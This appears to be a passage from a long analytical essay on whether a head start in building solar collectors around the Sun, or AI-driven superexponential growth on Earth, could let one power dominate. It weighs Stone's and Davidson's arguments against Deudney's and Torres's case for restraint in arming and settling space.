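Stone also gives an example in money. A company or country spends $500 million to start the loop, and a rival that notices four years later has to spend $40 billion to draw level. Extending the example to other delays gives:

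| Head start | Leader's advantage | Leader's share of the total | Rival's cost to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 times | 75% | $1.5 billion |
| 2 years | 9 times | 90% | $4.5 billion |
| 4 years | 80 times | 99% | $40 billion |
| 8 years | 6,400 times | 99.98% | $3.2 trillion |

The United States or China could raise $40 billion but not easily $3.2 trillion, so a rival has perhaps five or six years in which it can catch up simply by spending enough money. Stone adds that money may not be enough, because building and launching 80 times as much hardware could take so long that the leader pulls far ahead again.

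But under this formula, the ratio of the leader's capacity to its rival's doesn't change over time, even though the gap in watts becomes enormous. A leader with a one-year head start has three times its rival's capacity after five years and also after thirty. Davidson makes the same point about national economies. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will always be eight times the size. (He thinks AGI could make larger economies grow faster than smaller ones, but that effect could begin on Earth.) In Stone's own illustration, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years, which is a big advantage but still leaves the second mover with about a sixth of the total.

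Growth also has a limit. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls the point at which demand equals the Sun's entire output the "Dyson Limit", after which further growth requires other stars. If the parties reach that limit without taking anything from each other, their shares become permanent. A four-year head start would then give the leader 99 percent of the Sun's output, which most people would call domination, and a one-year head start would give it 75 percent. This supports Davidson's first claim, but nothing in this scenario increases a lead.

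A lead can also shrink. If the rival's machines double every six months instead of every 7.6, the rival erases a one-year head start in less than four years and a four-year head start in about fifteen, well before anyone finishes a swarm. Reinvestment matters at least as much. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) simulates a slower design built from Mars, in which the builders choose how much of the swarm's power to use for expanding it. Exponential growth takes 115 years to begin if they use 30 percent, but if they use 99 percent, they can supply the whole world's present power use in about 45 years. A country that started first but sent most of the energy home to its voters could lose to one that started later and reinvested more.

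So a short head start leads to domination only if something else holds the rival back or makes the leader grow faster. Stone and others have suggested several such mechanisms.

### Hiding the early years

Stone suggests that a first mover could pass for an asteroid mining company. Collectors about a millimetre thick would be almost invisible from Earth if they were edge-on to it, and an asteroid on the far side of the Sun would be out of view altogether. If anyone noticed the collectors, the owner could say they were for powering the mine. Stone gives the disguise only about a 20 percent chance of working, and not for long, but staying hidden for one extra year would be worth a factor of three.

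The deception is harder than it sounds. A collector that stays edge-on to Earth has to keep turning as the two move around the Sun, which reduces the sunlight it collects, and a telescope somewhere else can still see it. The far side of the Sun isn't a safe hiding place either. By 2011, NASA's two STEREO probes had moved far enough apart to watch both sides of the Sun at once.

The bigger problem is the array's size, which would make it impossible to pass off as the power supply for a mine. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a thousandth of a full swarm would cover about 80,000 times the Earth's surface area. At Stone's pace, the array would have matched the Earth's surface area about ten years before it reached that size. Even then, it would have been intercepting over 25 times as much sunlight as the Earth does and giving off a great deal of heat.

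Astronomers might well miss the project in its first few years, because one square kilometre that grows 80-fold is still only 80 square kilometres. At that stage, the effort on Earth would probably give it away. One critic of Stone's argument replied that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet, that the groups working on the parts are separate and short of money, and that closing the gap quickly would take a joint research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. This seems right for any attempt in the near future, but it is weaker if AI systems do the research inside one company and asteroid mines are already common.

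It is uncertain whether they will be common. *The surprising case for space mining* (Wood-Osterwald, 2026) argues that extraction could begin within five to ten years. But *Asteroider värda biljoner?* (Colliander, 2026) reported in December that the International Copper Study Group had found most metals to be more concentrated in ores on Earth than in asteroids. Shareholders would therefore question a company that spent billions on bringing ordinary metals to Earth. Mining metal for use in space is a better cover story because it saves the cost of launching the metal from Earth, though cheaper rockets reduce that saving.

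### Building closer to the Sun

In another of Stone's mechanisms, which doesn't require secrecy, a party places its collectors nearer the Sun than its rival's and takes the light before it reaches them. The rival would respond by building closer still, and the race inward would continue until the collectors melted or could no longer get rid of their heat. Stone concludes that the party with the best design might win everything, which makes a stable division of the Sun less likely.

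The race toward the Sun is plausible because moving closer saves material. At half the distance, a collector needs only a quarter of the area to catch the same amount of light. There is also plenty of room to move closer, since a dark iron plate that radiates from both sides would not melt until it was about 5 million km from the Sun, less than a tenth of Mercury's distance. Electronics would fail much farther out, though.

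Shade is less impressive as a weapon. Closer orbits are faster, so a collector that passes in front of a rival's soon moves out of the way. The inner party therefore can't keep a chosen target dark. It can only dim the light for everyone farther out, roughly in proportion to how much of the Sun it has covered, so covering 10 percent of it takes away about 10 percent of their light. To starve its rivals it would need to cover nearly all of the Sun, and by then it would have won anyway. Shading would help finish a contest that was already lopsided, but it would do very little for a party with a one-year lead and a thousandth of a swarm.

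The latecomer might even have the advantage. If it learns from the first party's mistakes and designs collectors that tolerate more heat, it can build inside the first party's swarm.

### Scarce places and early experience

In a November podcast, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed other advantages of going first. Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) lists them as scarce orbital slots, more chances to iterate, space robotics, and mass that doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

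The last of these adds less than it appears to. A party with a factory on an asteroid no longer needs to lift everything out of Earth's gravity, which is a huge saving, but its rival gets the same saving when its own factory starts up. The head-start calculation already includes this benefit, so counting it again would exaggerate the lead.

Experience is more likely to give the leader a growing advantage. A party that has built ten generations of mining robots knows what breaks, so its eleventh generation may double faster than a rival's first. That faster growth would widen the ratio between the two over time. How much it widens depends on how well the leader keeps its secrets. Davidson's main doubt about one country outgrowing the rest on Earth is that the others can buy, steal or take apart what the leader invents. Robots on an asteroid would be harder to steal than robots on Earth, but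 their designs would presumably still be on computers on Earth.

Some places are also scarce. Stone worries that whoever holds places like asteroids, the lunar poles and propellant depots when AGI arrives could keep an advantage that AGI wouldn't erase. The best sites at the lunar poles, with ice and long periods of sunlight, are few. Whether bulk material for a swarm is scarce depends on the engineering. The whole asteroid belt has less than one percent of Mercury's mass. If collectors average half a millimetre of iron, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's mass budget, the belt isn't nearly enough and the party that holds Mercury has a near-monopoly. If they are mostly film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, the design described as most likely in the same paper, the belt could supply everyone.

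Orbits around the Sun might become scarce as well. A swarm that catches light going in every direction needs orbits with many different tilts, and those orbits cross. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes work by the astronomer Brian Lacki on unguided swarms, in which collisions begin after roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the star that the swarm covers. At Mercury's distance, where an orbit takes 88 days, collisions would begin in about two and a half years for an unguided swarm covering 10 percent of the Sun.

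An early builder could fill the best orbits and tell everyone else that entering them was too dangerous. But a rival that already had collectors there could threaten to stop steering them and risk collisions. The larger party would have more to lose, so crowding gives the smaller one more bargaining power than one would expect from the ratio of their outputs.

### Using the energy as a weapon

Stone thinks the leader could also use its energy to destroy the second mover, perhaps with lasers or projectiles, but says it is unclear exactly how. If this worked, it would turn a three-to-one lead into a monopoly, which none of the peaceful mechanisms clearly does.

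A party trying to dominate through space would be vulnerable at first. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be…* points out that large, thin structures in space are fragile. A superintelligence on Earth might wreck one with a projectile that cost far less than the structure, so Earth should have the upper hand in the early years. The balance would shift only when the swarm's output had grown far beyond anything possible on Earth. Until then, everyone could see the party's growing power and could still stop it.

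Its rivals would have a strong reason to act during that period. RAND, the American policy research organisation, warns in a study of first-mover advantage in military space that planners have to consider how an adversary would perceive and answer a first move. This warning is even more relevant here, because a rival that expects to be helpless in ten years has little to gain by waiting. After that period, much would depend on the size of the lead. A rival with a quarter of the Sun's output would have nearly 10^26 watts to fight with. A rival with a hundredth would be far more vulnerable, unless defence across interplanetary distances is much easier than attack.

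### Would rivals wait?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, accepts that a one-year gap would be decisive, but he thinks this is why there won't be one. Self-replicating industry that works in space should also work on Earth, so every power with the technology would already be racing to grow as fast as it could. Waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. Kokotajlo also considers much faster growth than Stone does. If industry doubled every month, a one-year head start would make the leader's industry about 4,000 times as large as its rival's.

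Stone replies that powers might choose different strategies. A country that was falling behind on Earth could put all its resources into space while the leader concentrated on factories at home. It would have the best chance if it already had mines and factories in space, if the others were too busy surviving to make long-term investments, or if it was willing to damage its own economy and security to get ahead. Stone also concedes that greater intelligence on Earth could beat a swarm, for example if the swarm's owner had only AGI and someone on Earth had superintelligence.

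Kokotajlo's reply works well against a secret or accidental head start among equals, but less well when rivals want to keep up and can't. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital rocket in 2015, in full public view, and nobody outside the United States managed it in the next ten years. The incentives were much weaker than they would be in a race for the Sun, but the task was also much easier. Stone's scenario is therefore most plausible if a single power openly has most of the rockets, mines and robots already when fast growth begins. Even if that power published its plans, a rival might be unable to launch 80 times as much hardware in time.

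## The case that control will be settled on Earth

A power that had most of the world's rockets, mines and robots might not need space to dominate everyone else. AI systems run in data centres on Earth, and the first robots they design will come out of existing factories, so a large lead in AI would change the balance of power on Earth first. By the time anyone could build a useful number of solar collectors around the Sun, one party might be able to forbid everyone else from building them. Even Stone, who is unusually worried about space, thinks the contest on Earth will matter most.

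The leader in AI could use weapons to gain control. In an online discussion of Davidson's Forethought essay, someone who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, considered a world in which AI had sped up progress 100-fold. A six-month lead would then be worth about 50 years of ordinary military progress, enough for a small country to defeat a large one. Davidson sets war aside and asks whether the leader could gain control peacefully, by growing faster than everyone else.

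### Growth that speeds up

Davidson's Superexponential Growth Argument is that AGI could make an economy's growth rate rise as the economy gets bigger, so the ratio of a leader's economy to its rivals' would increase instead of staying constant.

With AGI and capable robots, a country could spend its output on more labour as well as more machines. The extra labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour. Some of that labour would do research to improve the technology, so each doubling of the economy would take less time than the last.

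Forethought illustrates this with a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Suppose the world consists of two blocs with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/600 per year:

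| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller bloc never shrinks, but after nine years it is only two and a half times as rich as it was at the start, while the larger bloc is ten times as rich as it was. The smaller bloc stays exactly five years behind, so its output in year nine equals the larger bloc's in year four. The gap in output widens because the larger bloc doubles more times in each successive five-year period.

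The equation gives the larger bloc infinite output in year ten, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth before some limit sets in. How dominant the leader becomes depends on how fast growth gets before then. A footnote to the Forethought essay estimates how fast growth would have to be for the leader to dominate. At today's growth rate of 3 percent, a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's. World output now doubles roughly every 30 years, so growth would have to become about 15 times faster.

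### Trade and foreign suppliers

The equation treats each economy as if it grew alone. Countries that trade grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries formed a bloc and k stayed at 1/600, the American share would fall to about 6 percent in seven years. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies.

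Davidson thinks AI could let one country produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If AI multiplied American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have over 70 percent, and the same increase would give China two-thirds. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. The British comparison is weak support, though, because Britain took four centuries to reach 8 percent, and other countries then copied its machines and caught up.

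A leader with more than half of world output would still depend on others for essential goods. No country can make advanced computer chips alone. The machines that print them come from ASML, a Dutch company, and if the United States broke with the Netherlands, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output and could still outgrow the rest, or it could threaten to stop trading to get better terms. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, which would slow its growth without making it poorer.

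Under the equation, a sudden break in trade delays the larger bloc's explosive growth much more if it happens early. If the bloc's output falls from 60 to 20 at the start, explosive growth arrives after 30 years instead of ten. If the bloc waits until its output is 600, and output then falls to 200, the delay is only two years. So a leader has good reason to keep trading until its growth is already very fast, but its rivals can learn a lot from it in the meantime.

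### Why copying is the hardest problem

Davidson finds the copying of technology the most convincing objection. Trade and foreign suppliers raise the size a leader needs and the price it pays, but copying undermines the reason that bigger economies would grow faster. The leader has to make each discovery itself, while a smaller economy can adopt the results. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by doing this. In AI, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to build, by including a graph that showed performance rising with the computing power used for each answer.

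Companies in the leading country would spread the technology themselves because they would profit from it. AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI to instruct workers in German factories, which would then build advanced robots. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany too, and the German government could tax them. An American company that refused the business might lose it to an American or Chinese competitor.

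To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that made its own country richer. Forethought suggests two ways a government might come to do so. A small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI systems to control its trade. More probably, the United States and its allies could extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. An alliance would then dominate, and its members would still have to share power among themselves.

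*AI 2027* argues that copying the leader's technology would be too slow to matter. If that technology improves 100 times faster than normal, a rival that spends three months taking apart a new robot ends up with a design 25 years out of date by today's standards. *AI 2027* also argues that human spies would be useless inside a company staffed by AI systems.

Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, and that copying a finished product should be easier than inventing one. The other author answered that a leader could keep its best AI for itself, and that AI from a rival six months behind would be far worse. Davidson accepted that copying might fail while AI software was improving explosively. But once that improvement slowed, other countries would get AI nearly as good as the leader's, and they would have time to catch up if factories still took years to multiply. ASML might also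 refuse to help the leader cheaply, since it could wait six months and deal with the runner-up.

The two largely agree that the answer depends on whether a leader could build more than half of the world's useful machinery within about six months of the software levelling off. A leader that did so could cut everyone else off and outgrow them. Building machinery that fast would require robots and factories to double in a few months at most, which no large economy has come close to doing. No economy has had an unlimited supply of expert labour either, but on present evidence Davidson's caution seems better founded.

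### The danger of setting a precedent

If a bloc outgrew everyone else, its members would learn that some of them could do the same to the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who expected this might refuse to join the first bloc, since most of its members would later be excluded.

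Davidson doubts that this would stop anyone. Plotters stage coups even though they risk being overthrown in turn, and AI might help countries make binding promises not to split. A single country has less to fear because its government can prevent a breakaway. Allies might trust each other because they share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy. But elections can change what an ally wants, so the precedent is a bigger problem for an alliance, which Davidson considers the most likely kind of leader.

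### Economists expect much slower growth

All of this depends on growth accelerating enormously, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to have that effect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group predicted American growth of about 2.5 percent a year. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists still forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, a rate at which output doubles in 20 years. Their reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure.

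Doubts about AI itself explain little of this. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are "extremely bullish" on AI's abilities but still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They write that standard theory allows explosive growth only if automation spreads quickly through the whole economy, AI automates research, and people keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap. If people instead spend the savings on scarce land or on services they want from a human, those slower-growing parts of the economy hold back total growth.

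Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) get growth of 15 percent a year by 2030, but only in an "extreme" scenario where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. At that rate output doubles about every five years, which is still slower than Davidson's argument needs.

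These forecasts are good evidence against one country outgrowing the world by the early 2030s, but weaker evidence about later decades, which Moll and Imas leave open. National output is also an imperfect measure of power. A government that wanted robots and weapons could keep buying them even if its citizens preferred to spend on restaurants and live music, so its industrial strength could grow much faster than its economy as a whole. But if growth stays near 4 percent, a rapid build-up in space becomes doubtful too, because it would rely on the same robots.

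### Does space add anything?

In a comment on Stone's model of three successive contests, Davidson guessed that Earth has room for so many orders of magnitude of growth that one party could gain a decisive strategic advantage without leaving it. If so, it is unclear how much a second contest over the Sun's energy would add. Davidson noted that the guess might be wrong.

The two-bloc example supports this. When the larger bloc reaches 98 percent, total output is about 61 times its starting level. If energy use rose from today's level by the same factor, it would still be less than 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Sunlight would therefore not stop growth before that point, though waste heat, mineral shortages or public opposition to so much construction might.

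Stone agreed that the two arguments are similar and accepted that the second contest might matter little. But space might give the first mover advantages that Earth does not. The first mover might shut others out of orbit, reach resources first and defend them, or start its industrial explosion there before anyone else. That last advantage might pay off only in the long run, once growth on Earth had slowed or reached a limit. Stone was unsure about some of these advantages, and they matter only if someone can still compete when Earth's growth runs out.

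### Would AGI make today's space policy irrelevant?

If control is settled on Earth first, writing rules for space now might be a waste of effort. A superintelligence that took control against human wishes would ignore them, and one that served humanity well could quickly write better ones.

Yarrow Bouchard, who doubts that AGI is near, made a version of this argument in reply to *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025). If AGI arrives in ten years and then makes progress ten times faster, ten years of work on space governance would take only one year after it arrives. Waiting for AGI would therefore delay the result from year ten to year eleven. If people could not trust AGI with the job, Bouchard argued, they should work on making it trustworthy instead of on space.

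Stone answered that AGI may arrive without settling who is in charge. Rival states might each control their own systems, or leaders might ignore good advice. AI might also be able to build factories in space but lack the wisdom to govern them. The powers of that time would inherit whatever already existed, including launch sites, mines, international institutions and military systems such as sensors at the Lagrange points. Ezell, who works on space governance, concedes that specific rules made before AGI may matter little, but expects the values of the leading space powers and parts of the legal framework to survive.

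Bouchard objected that the same argument applies to much more than space. If AGI freezes existing arrangements in space, it presumably also freezes dictatorships, military power and inequality on Earth. Nobody can fix all of those in ten years, so the sensible response would be to worry about AGI itself. This is a fair argument about priorities, but it doesn't show that work on space is useless, because an agreement on space may be achievable even if fixing all the other problems is not.

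One reason not to wait the extra year is that, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, it will be obvious who has power once superintelligence exists. Until then, every government has some reason to support limits on a single winner, because it might be one of the losers, but the winner will have no such reason afterwards. An early agreement could therefore secure limits that a later one could not, provided that the eventual leader honours it or others are strong enough to enforce it.

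### What would have to be true for space to decide the outcome

For space to decide who controls the future, at least two powers would have to still be able to defy each other after AGI arrived. That could happen if rivals copied technology quickly, or if nuclear weapons still protected the weaker side. Growth on Earth would then have to slow before one power's share became overwhelming, while machines in space could keep multiplying. The powers on Earth would also have to be unable or unwilling to destroy those machines while they were still few and fragile.

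Finally, somebody would have to gain a larger share in space than they had on Earth, for example through a head start that others couldn't make up or by keeping rivals out of orbit. Otherwise, expansion into space would only preserve the balance of power that existed on Earth.

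## The case for restraint in arming and settling space

The arguments so far have been about who would win a contest in space, and whether the winner would emerge in orbit, around the Sun or on Earth. Advocates of restraint want to avoid the contest because they think the weapons and settlements it produced would endanger everyone, including the winner.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, made the fullest case for this view in *Dark Skies* (2020). He supports many space activities, such as monitoring the climate, checking arms-control agreements and tracking asteroids, but he wants humanity to give up colonies on Mars and the asteroids, along with very large structures in space. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, quotes his verdict that ambitious expansion is "deeply undesirable for humanity and the Earth for at least several centuries".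 Crawford (2022), in a review of *Dark Skies*, writes that Deudney doesn't reject expansion forever, because he accepts that people must eventually leave the Earth to survive.

### From rockets to world government

Deudney starts with the history of rockets as weapons. The rocket that launched Sputnik 1 was an intercontinental ballistic missile, and Wernher von Braun, who led development of the American Moon rocket, had built the V-2 for Nazi Germany. Deudney counts ballistic missiles as space technology because they fly through space to their targets. He concludes that "the single most consequential impact of actual space activities" has been a higher risk of nuclear war.

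Al Globus, who defends settlement, replies in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that this is "a little like attributing tank warfare to the automotive industry". The American space programme stopped using these missiles after its first launchers, and giving up settlement now would not remove them. That is true, but Deudney may only need to make a weaker point. Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, guesses that Deudney tells this history to undercut the usual assumption that going into space is good for humanity.

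Deudney's next premise is about energy. At 20 km per second, a rock carries nearly 50 times as much energy as the same mass of TNT. Anyone who can move large objects around the solar system, for mining or to protect the Earth, can also use them as weapons. Globus thinks asteroids would make poor weapons because they are slow to arrive and easy to track, but the premise covers any heavy, fast-moving object.

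The third premise is that settlements would drift apart and become rivals. People living on Mars or in space stations would have to adapt their technology, and perhaps their bodies, to places very unlike Earth, and their values would change too. Deudney also draws on colonial history. European powers fought each other over new territory, and powers expanding into space might do the same, even though no one already lives there.

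Globus answers that space has so much energy and material that wars over resources would become obsolete. This would be reassuring if demand stayed constant, but the case for rapid industrial growth assumes that demand keeps doubling, and a few dozen doublings would use up the Sun's entire output.

Finally, Deudney expects expansion to favour harsh, centralised government. Building and protecting huge structures in space might require a single authoritarian state, and even a democratic world government might turn tyrannical with armed settlements overhead. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, explains that Deudney thinks a world government would have little reason to build up its forces unless it faced outside enemies such as hostile colonies.

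Globus objects that the classic totalitarian states faced no more danger than countries that stayed free. That claim fits the Soviet Union poorly, because Germany invaded it in 1941. The comparison between North and South Korea is better, since both faced a similar threat and only the North became totalitarian in the long run. It shows that outside threats don't always produce tyranny, but they could still make it more likely.

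Deudney quantifies none of this, as Globus complains, so the total risk is hard to estimate. The premises also rest heavily on human settlers, and Fenwick points out that Deudney says little about how AI would affect settlement. If robots do the building while most people stay home, rivalry would not depend on Martian settlers becoming strangers over centuries, because the robots' owners on Earth might be rivals from the start. The argument about diverging bodies then matters much less, while the arguments about energy and rivalry apply sooner.

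Deudney also worries that expansion would loosen limits on dangerous technologies, including superintelligence. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) finds that last example curious, arguing that colonists would know that distance gave them little protection from a hostile superintelligence, and that somebody will probably build one before or during settlement anyway.

### Torres and the problem of distance

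The philosopher Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, extended the argument to interstellar settlement in a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, and summarised it for the magazine *Nautilus*. Deudney's book, then unpublished, inspired the article. Torres argued that as people spread between stars, natural selection and deliberate changes to their bodies and brains would produce new species, which would struggle to understand each other. Each would arm itself in case the others were hostile, and the others would see those arms as a threat.

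On Earth, governments keep such fears in check by policing their citizens. Torres thinks the distances between stars would make such policing impossible. A ship leaving in 2018 for the planet Gliese 581 d, 20.4 light-years away, would arrive in 2098 at a quarter of the speed of light, and news of its arrival would reach Earth in 2118. Torres doesn't expect deterrence to work instead, because with so many civilisations a victim might not know which one to retaliate against. Torres concludes in the *Futures* article that every second of delay in colonising space is "immensely desirable".

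John Danaher (2018), in *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, sets out the argument in steps and finds that they support only the modest conclusion that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war. He suspects isolation would make war less likely, because colonies 200 light-years apart wouldn't compete for the same resources and would have little reason to care what the others were doing.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) that Torres treats very different kinds of settlement as if they were the same. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, so the worst problems would arise only with interstellar settlement, far in the future. He adds that people on Earth may diversify just as much through technology alone. If diversity leads to war, Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing it on Earth too,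 which Ćirković finds repugnant.

Gottlieb offers a rough limit on how far a government can reach. He cites Kevin Kohler's analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which concluded that a government can cope if a message takes up to about three months to arrive and an army up to about six. Mars is within both limits, at least when the planets are well placed for a launch, while the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, is beyond both. The outer solar system is close enough for messages but too far for armies with present rockets. A message can reach Pluto in about five hours, but a probe launched in 2006 took nine and a half years. Crawford argues that the solar system is, in effect, smaller than the United States of 1787, but he considers only messages, not the years a government might need to enforce its orders.

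### Does spreading out insure against extinction?

Defenders of settlement say restraint is the more dangerous choice, because a catastrophe on Earth could kill everyone if no one lived elsewhere. In Gottlieb's account of the argument, a disaster causes extinction only if it reaches every group of people. Settlements far apart would not all suffer the same disasters, so having several makes extinction much less likely.

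How much less depends on which disasters would spare a settlement. Suppose, for a given century:

- L is the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone on Earth but spare a distant settlement.
- C is the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone wherever they lived.
- W is the chance that expansion itself causes a war that kills everyone.

For small risks, the chance of extinction is about L + C if people stay on Earth and W + C if they spread out, where L is the risk present only if they stay, W is the risk present only if they spread out, and C is the risk common to both. Settlement therefore lowers the chance of extinction only if W is smaller than L. As Gottlieb notes, a hostile superintelligence probably belongs in C, so settling Mars would give little protection if AI is the main danger.

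Natural disasters don't add much to L over the period Deudney has in mind. Ćirković gives the traditional estimate of the risk of extinction from an asteroid as about one in 100 million per year, or roughly three in a million over three centuries. Crawford, who favours settlement, suspects Deudney is right that malicious use of an asteroid would be a bigger danger over that time than a natural impact. The case for settling space quickly therefore has to rest on human-caused disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

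Settlement would also take a long time to protect humanity from extinction. Gottlieb cites an estimate that it would take at least a century to build a Martian colony able to feed a million people, though advanced robots might shorten this. Until a colony can survive alone, it adds some risk of conflict without providing that protection. Crawford's better argument against waiting is that a civilisation that puts off settlement for centuries could lose the wealth or the will to do it later.

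### Weapons, industry and the stars

Restraint could apply to weapons in Earth orbit, large-scale industry or settling other stars, and the downsides of holding back are very different in each case.

Weapons in orbit are the most familiar problem. *In Search of Global Security* (McKenna, 2021) contrasts Deudney's proposals with Dolman's plan for American control of low orbit. Deudney wants limits on testing and deploying anti-satellite weapons, as part of a wider programme to abolish ballistic missiles and nearly all nuclear weapons. Perkovich (2022), in a sympathetic review, argues that well-being on Earth depends on enforcing rules that keep orbit usable.

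Self-interest encourages restraint, because debris from destructive weapons threatens the satellites of whoever creates it. A government that stops testing these weapons gives up something it might not want to use anyway. It can also resume testing later, although it might be unprepared if war came first. But armies already use jammers, so a state that gave them up alone would lose something valuable.

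The longer a power restrains its space industry, the further it falls behind a rival that keeps building. On Stone's figures, a power that waited four years while a rival built solar collectors would find the rival 80 times ahead. Deudney's "several centuries" of restraint is far longer than the few decades Stone allows for building a swarm. A ban would also be hard to define, since a small asteroid mine and the first stage of a swarm might look the same. A cap on the total area of collectors would be easier to check than a ban on mining, because a large array is almost impossible to hide.

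Milligan adds that restraint could hinder science, a drawback Deudney underrates. Studying Venus helped scientists understand how a greenhouse effect can run out of control, and Milligan thinks work of that kind would suffer without larger infrastructure in space. This is a fair objection to banning nearly everything beyond Earth orbit, but not to banning a Dyson swarm.

Humanity would lose least by delaying the settlement of other stars. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from destroying itself and works out what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes it the second of three stages, after humanity secures itself against catastrophe and before it sets out to fulfil its potential. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) includes the first serious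 efforts at space settlement among the events that people have reason to delay because they might lock in values.

Most past societies accepted practices, such as slavery, that now seem monstrous, and ours is unlikely to be the first without serious moral mistakes. If fast probes carried our values to millions of stars, nobody could call them back after discovering an error. Ordinary life and growth could continue while we reflected on those values, as long as nobody took a step that others couldn't undo.

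Waiting to settle space means losing access to some galaxies, because the universe is expanding. Galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light-years away are already out of reach, even for a ship travelling at almost the speed of light, and that limit shrinks by about one light-year every year. The reachable volume therefore shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion each year (3 ÷ 16.5 billion, since volume scales with the cube of distance). A thousand-year pause would reduce it by about one part in 5.5 million.

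That is still a vast number of stars, and Bostrom called the loss from delay "astronomical waste" in a 2003 paper. But he calculated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. On that reasoning, a pause is worthwhile if it makes a good outcome even slightly more likely.

It is harder to see how such a pause would start, or who would decide it was over. MacAskill himself thinks a long reflection is unlikely and treats it as an ideal to approximate. He also describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people would have to fix some institutions in place to keep everything else open. AI might do much of the thinking and shorten the reflection from centuries to years, but people would first need good reason to trust its judgement about values.

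Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, expects space settlement to increase total suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he would still let others pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards.

### If only some hold back

Those who ignore any kind of restraint can exploit those who practice it. Ćirković applies this even to aliens, who would take the galaxy if humans declined to settle it. A human rival is a more urgent worry, and whether a government should hold back depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to cheat.

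Suppose, for illustration, that a government values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival expands |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 100 | 0 |
| **Government expands** | 80 | 40 |

In this example, expanding alone is worth less than mutual restraint because, if Deudney is right, even the winner would face new dangers. Holding back is the better choice only if the government thinks its rival's chance of cheating is below one in three. Good inspections might give it that much confidence. But if the government values expanding alone at 120, it does better by expanding however much it trusts its rival, and only a penalty will change its mind.

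*Dark Skies* can be read as an attempt to persuade governments that the first set of numbers is right. A 2023 review of the book on the Bayesian Investor blog objects that Deudney gives little support for his prediction that his policies would turn out better. Milligan doubts that the size of the danger would matter much even if everyone accepted it, because nuclear weapons are also immensely dangerous and he sees no realistic way to get rid of them without very different political institutions. McKenna likewise sees no guarantee that states would keep to Deudney's plan to develop asteroid deflection only together.

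If persuasion fails, somebody has to enforce the rules, which would mean watching every launch site, inspecting factories, and stopping a rocket or wrecking a mine if its owner refused to cooperate. That is very close to the gatekeeper's role Dolman wanted for the United States. Fenwick thinks Deudney doesn't deal adequately with the coercion needed to keep humanity on Earth. The omission is serious because Deudney's case against settlement depends partly on a peaceful world government having no enemies to arm against, but a government that had to stop its own people from leaving would need weapons and surveillance anyway.

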